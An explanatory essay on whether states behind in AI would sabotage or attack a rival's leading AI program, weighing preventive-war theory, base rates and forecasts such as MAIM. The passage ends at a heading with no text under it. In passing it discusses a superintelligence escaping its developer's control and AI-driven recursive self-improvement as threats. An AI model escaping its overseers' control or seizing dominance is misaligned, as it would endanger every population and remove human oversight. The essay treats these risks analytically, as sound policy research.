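# Does the rarity of preventive war show that states will not attack a rival's leading AI program?

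## Preventive war, power shifts and base rates

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that historians have found this reasoning behind decisions for war across nearly three millennia. In 1904, for example, Japan attacked Russia because Japanese leaders wanted to act before the trans-Siberian railway let Russia bring its full strength to East Asia. This history is newly relevant because several American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state sees a rival getting close, does the history of preventive war give any reason to think the state will or won't attack?

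In this section, the leader is the state with the most advanced AI program, and the laggard is a rival state that is behind it. The laggard has most cause to fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the leader to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that AI could produce such a lead, but add that foreign governments may come to fear one anyway. Some analysts expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, a claim known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Others reply that states have seldom gone to war only to stop a rival from growing stronger.

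### Prevention and preemption

A preventive attack is any forcible act meant to stop or slow a rival's rise, from covert sabotage to air strikes to war. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was a preventive attack that did not lead to war. A preemptive attack is a first strike against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike, as when Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria in June 1967. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND Corporation monograph, says that a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later.

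People often confuse preemptive and preventive war. The Bush administration described its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, and Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, writes of "pre-emptive war" to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence. In the older usage, both are preventive. The distinction matters legally because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one. The two kinds of attack also rely on different evidence, since a preemptor has to judge whether existing forces are about to move, whereas a state behind in AI would be acting on a forecast of what its rival will be able to do some years from now. The line can still blur. At Osirak the danger was distant but the chance to remove it was closing, and a state behind in AI could face the same situation.

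The category's lower boundary is less settled. Levy counts only military force as preventive war and lists covert action among the alternatives to it. *Striking First* includes much smaller acts, such as the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, an engineer who was designing a "supergun" for Iraq. A laggard that wrecked the leader's data centers by cyberattack would have made a preventive attack without starting a preventive war, so a record of wars alone could miss attacks of this kind.

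### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so there is always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to agree on one when power is shifting, and Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism underlies several other kinds of conflict.

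A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength, so a bargain that would avoid war may fail. This is called the commitment problem. Suppose a declining state is still fairly strong. If it fights today, it can expect a share of the stake in line with its present chance of winning, so its rising rival must offer at least as much to keep the peace. The most the rival can hand over at once is everything in dispute for the present period, and it can only promise the rest for later periods. By then the rival will be stronger and will gain by breaking its promise, and no court or police force stands above the two states to stop it. The declining state anticipates this, so it values the promise only at what it could still extract by force after power has shifted. If that amount plus what the rival hands over now is less than the declining state expects from fighting today,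 it attacks.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. This can happen even if neither state is malicious, both agree on who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims, and the declining state does not expect an invasion. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Even if Russia had promised restraint there, everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once its army had grown. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive caused the war by itself, but it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

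Delaney applies the argument to AI. States normally keep treaties because breaking them would damage their trade, alliances or reputation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be immune to such penalties, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. Patell and Guest add a difficulty that Fearon's model leaves out. Even if the leading state's current government sincerely intends to show restraint, another government may replace it, or the same people may come to want more once dominance is within reach.

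### When attacking pays

The argument fits into one inequality. Let the stake be worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. Let p1 be the laggard's chance of winning a war before the shift, p2 its chance afterwards, and c the cost of war to it. The discount factor d is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, so that holding the stake for ever is worth 1/(1−d) today. The laggard attacks if

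p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, p2/(1−d) − c)

On the left is the value of fighting now, on the assumption that the winner keeps the stake for good. On the right, the 1 is the whole stake for the present period. The inequality thus assumes that the rival makes the best offer it can, because if the laggard would turn that down it would turn down anything. The remaining term is the laggard's position from the next period on. Its rival will then concede just enough to make fighting not worth the laggard's while, and will concede nothing if the laggard would lose by fighting anyway, hence the floor at zero. (Fearon writes the condition in terms of the rising state's chances and has no floor. Where the floor does not bind, the two versions agree.)

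Suppose d is 0.9, which makes the stake worth 10 in total, c is 1, and the odds today are even, so p1 is 0.5. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the laggard. If the shift will lower its chance of winning only to 0.45, accepting the shift is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so accepting is better. If its chance will fall to 0.3, accepting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so fighting is better. The tipping point is a little above 0.43, so a surprisingly small drop from 0.5 is enough to make fighting better, because the loss from fighting in this example is only a tenth of the stake's value.

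A decisive strategic advantage corresponds to p2 = 0. The laggard can then expect nothing after the present period, so accepting is worth 1, and war is the better choice only if c is below 4. Even total loss of the stake therefore does not always justify war.

Two features of the AI case move that ceiling in opposite directions. A state that values its survival above the stake will accept a higher cost, and Patell and Guest think a government facing a threat to its country's existence might consider even the risk of nuclear war worth running. But the usual model assumes a strong state in decline, and a state that is behind in AI may already be the weaker party, which lowers p1. Levy observes that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger rivals that are still gaining, with Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

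The table shows both effects for p2 = 0 and d = 0.9. In the last column, the laggard also values its survival at 10, as much as the whole stake. It loses this value immediately if it fights and is defeated, or one period later if it gives in.

| Chance of winning now (p1) | Highest acceptable cost, stake only | Highest acceptable cost, with survival worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
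| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In most rows of the table, a lagging state will accept twice the losses if its survival is at stake, but in the last row this makes no difference. Survival strengthens the case for an attack only to the extent that the attack has a real chance of securing it, so desperation alone does not make a hopeless attack worthwhile.

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war settles the dispute permanently. An attack on data centers might only delay the leader, and Levy notes that a strike may not be worth its risks if the target can rebuild within a few years. So p1 has to be the chance of stopping the leader permanently, which could be much lower than the chance of destroying a building. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related criticism of the whole theory, which is that it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem that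 started the war. If the leader survives and resumes its program, the laggard faces the same choice again after already suffering the losses of one war.

The assumptions about bargaining also matter. Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction of the stake and that the declining state makes the offers. If both states are very patient, a war that would destroy a fifth of the stake is then worthwhile for the declining state only if the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If war would destroy a third, the shift must exceed 50 points, which is more than a state starting from even odds can lose. Peace is so much better for the declining state here because it proposes the terms and so keeps what fighting would have destroyed, even after the shift, when its rival is still reluctant to fight.

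For nuclear powers, that protection is a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The leader's forces raise c for a laggard considering an attack. The laggard's forces limit what the leader can later demand, so p2 = 0 is too pessimistic while those forces remain effective. The inequality therefore depends largely on whether AI could neutralize them, or on whether the laggard's government thinks it could. Karl Mueller stresses belief in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), describing preventive attack as a response to a rival's "real or imagined progress". Both probabilities are worried officials' estimates and could be badly wrong.

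### Base rates and reference classes

The inequality gives the conditions for an attack, but nobody can measure its terms for a future AI race. An analyst can instead use a base rate, which here is the share of past cases in which states in a comparable position attacked. Computing it takes judgment, because the analyst must choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to count.

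The choice of which episodes to count can determine the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that history contains 500 episodes in which one rival gained on another, and that five of them ended in preventive war. The base rate is 1 percent. If only 20 of those episodes involved a large and sudden shift, and all five wars came from those 20, the rate for such shifts is 25 percent. Both rates are correct, but someone who thinks AI would bring a large and sudden shift should not cite the 1 percent rate.

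Under the theory, most power shifts should pass peacefully. In the worked example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 was not worth a war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If so, preventive war would be rare even if states reliably attacked when they expected such a shift. The overall rarity of preventive war is therefore weak evidence about what a state does when it expects to lose nearly everything.

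The narrowest class isn't necessarily the best. One could count only cases where the shift is sudden, the declining state expects it to be permanent and is already the weaker side, and both states have nuclear weapons. Each condition is reasonable, but together they may leave no cases, and choosing among them can raise or lower the rate. Requiring sudden and permanent shifts will tend to raise it, while requiring a weaker attacker and nuclear weapons on both sides will tend to lower it.

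Counting the wars themselves is no easier. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy can think of no war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Scholars also disagree about individual cases. Levy treats Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as preventive, but *Striking First* excludes it on the ground that Japan wanted to clear the way for conquests in Southeast Asia. Levy cites Japan's 1904 war with Russia for its preventive motive, while Fearon uses it as an example of bargaining that failed because Russia underrated Japan's strength and Japan could not safely reveal it.

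Even a well-chosen reference class may suffer from a selection effect, meaning that the observed cases are not a fair sample. Rising states can see the danger of a preventive attack and act to avoid it. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own, which gave them less reason to attack. When that worked, the episode counts as a power shift without a war. It does not show how a declining state would have treated a rival that made no such concession, and an AI leader may be a rival of that kind.

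## The case that laggards will attack

Several writers expect an AI leader to be that kind of rival, one that can offer no concession a laggard could rely on, and they conclude that laggards will use force. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, at the high extreme. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

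### The argument for MAIM

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
2. Superpowers will therefore not accept a large disadvantage in AI.
3. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.
4. So sabotage, or the threat of it, is the default response to a bid for AI dominance.

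The first premise covers two different dangers. A leader that keeps control of its superintelligence could use it to disarm or coerce everyone else, and because of the commitment problem, it cannot reassure them in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics of MAIM, argues that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether the United States could deliberately build trust. A rival already unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether Washington wants it, might need only a little reassurance to hold back from war.

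Reassurance does not help with the second danger, that the leading state loses control of its AI. Other states would then face the AI itself, however peaceful the leading state's intentions, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even its allies would be gravely concerned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built in the near term to end in human extinction. In the notes to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it predicts that world leaders who understand this threat will probably be willing to use limited military force against a state that defies the agreement, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. But a leading state that shared this fear would have its own reason to stop, because its population would be in the same danger. An attack of this kind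 therefore requires the two governments to disagree about the risk.

The second premise requires that a small lead could become a large one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could be enough once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". The first state to reach that point might advance so quickly that its rivals could never catch up. In Schmidt's own cautionary scenario, as Fortune (2025) reported it, a competitor is only about six months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that those companies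 are wrong.

They support the third premise by citing the physical and organizational weaknesses of current AI projects. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down. The available attacks range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes.

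These premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because a government can find a disadvantage unacceptable and still find every way of preventing it worse. In the earlier inequality, the first two premises push the laggard's later chance of winning (p2) towards zero, and the third raises its present chance (p1). None of them determines c, the cost of attacking. The argument is therefore most convincing for deniable sabotage with a low c, and much less so for missile strikes on the territory of a nuclear power.

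Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to filling this gap when they answer critics who doubted that governments would have the foresight to act against a rival's AI program. They reply that intelligence services and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's data centers and prepare attacks on them, because that is their job even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect preparation, but political leaders would still decide whether to attack, and they would have to consider retaliation.

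### Prediction and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that it was unclear whether MAIM describes what states will do or proposes what they should do. Hendrycks and colleagues intend both. They say MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and they recommend that governments turn this situation into a stable system of deterrence, for example by agreeing which activities would provoke sabotage, setting out a ladder of escalating responses and letting rivals verify what their AI projects are doing.

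Someone can accept the prediction that laggards will attack without accepting the recommendation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter a leader, because it would lose its program whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked. If they are right, MAIM fails as a deterrent, but laggards have no less reason to attack. They may even attack more often, since a threat that fails to deter must be carried out or abandoned. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage would still slow a determined leader and reveal its intentions. They also maintain that if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

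The prediction is hard to test as it stands, because "sabotage or the threat of it" fits both a world with many attacks and a world with none. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Delaney makes it more precise, taking the United States as leader and China as laggard, and attaches a probability to each step:

| Step | Delaney's probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
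| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying all three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will accurately describe events. Multiplying only the first two gives the chance that China attacks effectively, about 42 percent. The difference matters because the 25 percent leaves out every case in which China attacks and the United States fights on.

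The 42 percent covers every action on Delaney's list, which runs from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear detonations high above the United States. The milder actions are much more likely, so most of the 42 percent must come from them rather than from airstrikes or war. An attack that delayed the program by only three months would not count, so the probability of some attempt should be higher than 42 percent. All these numbers are one analyst's judgments and are not based on how often states have attacked in the past.

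### Self-defense and changing norms

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI program "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defense with aggression. On their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and a rival that disables that state's project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war.

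MAIM's proponents describe it as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. Strictly, both are cases of prevention. Calling sabotage self-defense requires treating the acquisition of superintelligence as if it were already an attack. That is easier to defend if the leader could disarm its rivals before they had time to react, and harder if the leader would first need years of military development.

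The dispute matters for the forecast as well as the ethics, because a laggard's government is more likely to order an attack that it believes is justified. But its risk of retaliation depends on how the leading state sees the attack. If Americans regard their data centers as ordinary commercial property, they will see a strike on them as unprovoked, whatever Beijing or Moscow thinks. So the self-defense argument makes an attack much more likely only if the leading state accepts enough of it to limit its retaliation, and a state making a bid for dominance seems unlikely to do that.

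Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials grasp the implications, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney gives the same example but thinks governments might not rethink their policies in time. Cyberattacks are already normal, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior.

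The nuclear example shows that strategic norms can change completely, but the change was slow. The American doctrine of assured destruction came some two decades after the first atomic bombs, even though everyone had seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. David Abecassis warned that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply by citing projections that it would take months to years. Months may be enough to launch a cyberattack that officials prepared long before, but it is less clear that a government could decide in that time that bombing data centers is legitimate.

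### From the case for racing to the case for attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar forecast from their opponents' assumptions. Some Americans want the United States to race China to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman observe that this advice assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Under the same assumptions, China and Russia should find an American superintelligence as intolerable as the United States would find a Chinese one, so they have reason to stop it by force.

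The obvious objection is that the United States might retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish its AI program. In their scenario, the laggard therefore chooses a limited attack, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons, and hopes that both sides' fear of nuclear war will prevent escalation. If such an attack could remove the American lead, the laggard might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

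They find only three conditions under which a race would not carry a significant risk of war:

- **The laggard has not understood what superintelligence would mean.** In that case it is not racing either, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **The leader can hide its progress.** Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, given the energy, equipment and staff such a project would need.
- **The laggard thinks it has a good enough chance of winning.** This requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

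Espionage makes the third condition easier to meet, since a laggard that can steal the leader's models may have no need to attack. Better security makes it harder for the laggard to keep up, but also takes away its peaceful alternative to force.

Katzke and Futerman take their two assumptions from the racers without trying to prove them, so their result is conditional. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would be militarily decisive can reject both the race and the forecast that laggards will attack. The argument also has an internal problem, because the assumption that gives the laggard a motive to attack makes the attack less likely to stay limited. If superintelligence is a matter of survival, the leader will be as desperate to keep its program as the laggard is to stop it.

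They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that players who think the situation through can find an attack sensible. But the game was about "radically transformative" AI, so it cannot show whether real governments would believe they were facing such AI.

Katzke and Futerman think war is avoidable. They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too, and they recommend an agreement with verification. Their prediction applies if the United States races anyway.

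### The commitment problem and the danger of being seen to win

In the essay on AI and war, Delaney argues from Fearon's theory without relying on the racers' assumptions. The argument is stronger the more likely a decisive strategic advantage is, because only a leader that had one could break its promises without penalty. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining one. A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance should be put below 10 percent, which would make the case for risking a nuclear war look much weaker.

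Delaney argues that other countries would much prefer the leader's superintelligence to war if the leading country could guarantee to share the resulting wealth and leave them alone. New ways of making such promises credible could therefore change the forecast, and Delaney suggests two. Better lie detection might show whether political leaders mean to keep a treaty, and developers might build a superintelligence that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries.

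Fearon's theory has a second cause of war, private information, which Delaney thinks AI makes worse. Satellites can help a rival estimate how much computing capacity a country has, but they cannot show which algorithms are running. The problem will grow if companies keep their best models for internal use. Two governments that disagree about who is ahead, or by how much, will find it harder to agree on terms. Delaney therefore thinks more transparency would probably reduce the risk of war, but warns that it could also alarm a state that learned how far behind it was.

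*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* forecasts how superpowers would behave without an international agreement. In its main scenario, the laggard attacks if AI research is predictable or visible enough for it to realize that its position will worsen with time and that inaction will end in total loss. The result is a highly destructive war between superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want rivals to have more visibility into each other's projects because they think it makes deterrence stable.

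The two views are partly compatible. Transparency can prevent an attack based on a mistake, such as a false belief that a rival is about to reach superintelligence. But it does not solve the commitment problem for a laggard that correctly believes it is losing. Such a laggard would need the leader to slow down or to give a guarantee that would still hold after the leader wins.

### Why the forecasters set the low base rate aside

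None of these forecasts starts from a count of past power shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons, and China's nuclear program in the 1960s, which American officials considered attacking. They also cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Of these, only Stuxnet was an attack, and it did not start a war. Katzke and Futerman cite research linking arms races to conflict, but do not ask how often a state that was falling behind attacked. Delaney's essay on war gives no base rate. The later review treats the historical record as evidence against an attack, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict.

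Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think mutual sabotage may be the default but are very uncertain about it. They list three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They question whether leaders would attack data centers, because past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. But only the German case on their list took place during a war, so their precedents support the forecast that laggards will attack more than they suggest.

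In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have historically resorted to preventive war, citing the political scientist Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War*. They are unsure whether this would happen with AI, but think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's dominance, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The history they cite shows that states have sometimes attacked out of such a fear, but to estimate how often, one would also need the cases in which states had the same fear and did not attack.

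Those who expect an attack can argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state more than past power shifts did. Hendrycks and Khoja describe many traditional gaps in military power as "costly but bearable". A declining state could usually find allies, rearm or wait for its rival to weaken, and even a badly beaten one might recover a generation later. A state with sole access to superintelligence, they argue, could dominate its rivals completely. If no past power shift threatened permanent subordination, the rarity of preventive war shows only that states tolerate losses they can survive.

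This argument is a legitimate reason to distrust a base rate drawn from all power shifts, but it does not establish a higher one. Without the historical record, the forecast rests on theory and on guesses about how officials will think. The argument also concerns only what a laggard stands to lose by waiting, so it gives no reason to ignore evidence about the dangers of attacking, including the caution that nuclear powers have shown towards one another.

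The case also depends on what the laggard believes. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. That government would see the leader's gain as much like the power shifts that states have tolerated before, so the low base rate of preventive war would still apply.

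## The case that laggards will hold back

Writers who expect laggards to hold back seldom base their case on how rare preventive war has been either. Most think that an attacker would lose too much or achieve too little, or that governments will not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. Some even read the history of preventive war as a warning.

### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states to go to war. By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Their framework, which RAND published in a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four variables:

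- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, counting extortionate demands as well as war

The earlier inequality already includes the expected shift, the effectiveness of attack and its cost, roughly as p2, p1 and c. It leaves out perceived inevitability because Fearon assumes that a rival will press its advantage once it is stronger. A laggard that thinks the leader might leave it alone has less reason to fight, even if the leader could crush it.

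According to the study, as quoted in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if a government believes that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if it also expects the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. The government must also think that force would work and would not escalate into a general war as bad as the fate it was trying to avoid. A government that believed all this about an enemy bent on its destruction might "roll the iron dice" and attack.

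Doubt about any one of these beliefs is a reason to wait, so a framework that requires all of them will tend to give a low probability of attack. But the beliefs are linked. An official convinced that AI is about to improve itself rapidly will probably conclude, almost at once, that the shift will be large, sudden and hard to reverse.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. None of their four variables is a count of past wars, so anyone who cites the framework as evidence that states have seldom fought preventive wars is adding that claim themselves. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (in English, geopolitical risks in a race to AGI) draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, but its purpose is to identify what influences governments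 when they consider an attack, not to measure how often they carry one out.

Burdette also co-wrote *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025) with Mueller, Mitre and Hoak for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Patell and Guest cite the essay among works that explain why a rival might be tempted to attack, and place it at the low extreme of estimates of how likely an attack is.

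Even a low probability of preventive war can be worth worrying about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list it in *Against racing to AGI* as one of several independent ways AI development could end in catastrophe, and independent risks add up even if each is small.

### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash also find that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. On this view, the greater risk is that the leader will strike a rival that is about to catch up.

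This is surprising, since the laggard seems to have more to lose. A leader that loses its monopoly may only fall back to parity, whereas a laggard that fails to prevent a monopoly may end up at its rival's mercy. But the leader no longer has to guess whether AGI is possible, and its AI might make an attack more effective and retaliation less dangerous. If Burdette and Demelash are right, these advantages outweigh the laggard's stronger motive. That would fit Levy's observation that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals.

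A state that is behind in AI may still have the stronger armed forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers such a case, in which a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI before the United States. The United States would then be the laggard, or about to become one, and the report advises that Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers before China has AGI. A think tank's advice is poor evidence of what a president would order, but it shows that some American analysts already regard preventive strikes on a nuclear power as an option.

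### How sure a laggard has to be

A laggard's government will not know whether the leader is going to dominate it. Patell and Guest include a small model that shows how much this uncertainty matters. Let V be what the laggard would lose if the leader used a decisive strategic advantage against it, c the cost of a preventive conflict, and p the probability that the leader would use its advantage in this way. Waiting costs the laggard pV on average and fighting costs it c, so it should hold back as long as

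p ≤ c/V

In their model, p is the chance that a leader with peaceful intentions later turns aggressive. The same threshold applies if the laggard has other doubts, such as whether a decisive advantage is possible.

Suppose, with invented figures, that war would be a fifth as bad for the laggard as domination by the leader. The laggard should then attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 percent chance that the leader would gain one if so, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would then use it to threaten the laggard's survival. The chance of domination is then 12.5 percent, so the laggard holds back even though it is seriously worried.

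The threshold rises if the attack might fail. If an attack works only half the time, and failure leaves the danger unchanged, the laggard should attack only if the probability of domination is above 40 percent. If it works a quarter of the time, the threshold is 80 percent. If nuclear retaliation would be as bad as domination, c equals V and no probability is high enough to justify an attack.

But the same arithmetic favors sabotage. If the laggard's losses from a deniable cyberattack would be only a fiftieth of V, and the attack also works one time in four, the threshold is 8 percent. The laggard that put the chance of domination at 12.5 percent would therefore reject war and choose sabotage. So the skeptics can be right about war and the proponents of MAIM right about sabotage, and much of their apparent disagreement may come from using "attack" for both.

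The model also assumes that the laggard calculates calmly, using a definite value of p. In practice, RAND notes, uncertainty about AGI could make governments reluctant to take great risks while the size and timing of the danger are unclear, or it could make the pressure to act especially strong.

### Whether an attack would work, and when to launch it

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat behind MAIM is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

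This objection works better against a campaign to stop the leader permanently than against a strike meant to gain a year. Destroying a country's whole capacity to develop AI might well mean hitting hundreds of sites, but delaying its most advanced project might require hitting only a few. The RAND study, as Clark quotes it, recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. That advice would be unnecessary if the leader's program were already spread across hundreds of equally important targets.

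Ordinary weapons can reach data centers. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because that war was already under way and the data centers were outside American territory, the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

Timing may be a harder problem. Rehman and his co-authors doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious point at which a state should attack. They add that if the leader reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it could then prevent the attack. A laggard therefore has to act early, when the evidence is weakest, or risk being too late. Governments usually struggle to order something irreversible on weak evidence, and each month of delay can seem reasonable at the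 time.

The same commentary also warns that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each state watched the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. This warning is a little hard to reconcile with a forecast of restraint. If a misreading could set off an attack, poor intelligence might make attacks less deliberate without making them less frequent. One possible reply is that the warning applies to a world in which governments have adopted MAIM as doctrine and planned strikes, and that without such a doctrine, ambiguous intelligence is more likely to lead to further discussion than to an attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect the preparations to happen anyway, and a government with an attack ready might be tempted to use it even without a doctrine.

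### Gradual progress

Mazarr's main argument is that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, through many small steps rather than one recognizable leap. He thinks some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains. He also expects discoveries to take years to become tangible advantages, because people still have to validate them and manufacture the results. If he is right, no single moment would offer the leader complete dominance or force the laggard to choose between war and submission.

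The bargaining model gives this argument some support. In the earlier example, a sudden fall in the laggard's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3 made fighting better than accepting the shift. If the same fall comes in four steps of 0.05, fighting at the start is still worth 4, but accepting the first step can be worth up to 4.15. At the second step, fighting is worth 3.5 and accepting can be worth up to 3.7, and accepting remains better at each later step. The laggard ends up just as weak, but war is never its best choice along the way.

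But the leader has to keep making concessions to preserve peace. To stop the laggard from fighting before the first small step, it must give up 85 percent of the stake for that period, compared with 40 percent if the balance of power were steady. Gradual change makes a peaceful bargain possible, but a leader that expects to be dominant in a few years may see little reason to concede so much now. What counts as gradual also depends on how fast governments can negotiate. Diplomats would face several advances within six months as one large shift, even if engineers saw them as small steps.

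Others doubt that progress will stay gradual. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing process may already be visible, because so much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. When he wrote in early 2026, American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not see a profound disadvantage approaching. He concedes that this could change if one clear threshold emerged and made either side confront possible strategic defeat.

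Mazarr's confidence that laggards will hold back comes from a forecast about technology and from his view that attacks would be impractical and extremely risky, not from the rarity of preventive war. He treats history as a reason to worry about the transition, because great powers facing the prospect of subjugation "have sometimes lashed out in preventive wars". If his forecast is wrong, that history counts against his conclusion.

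### Mutual restraint and resilience

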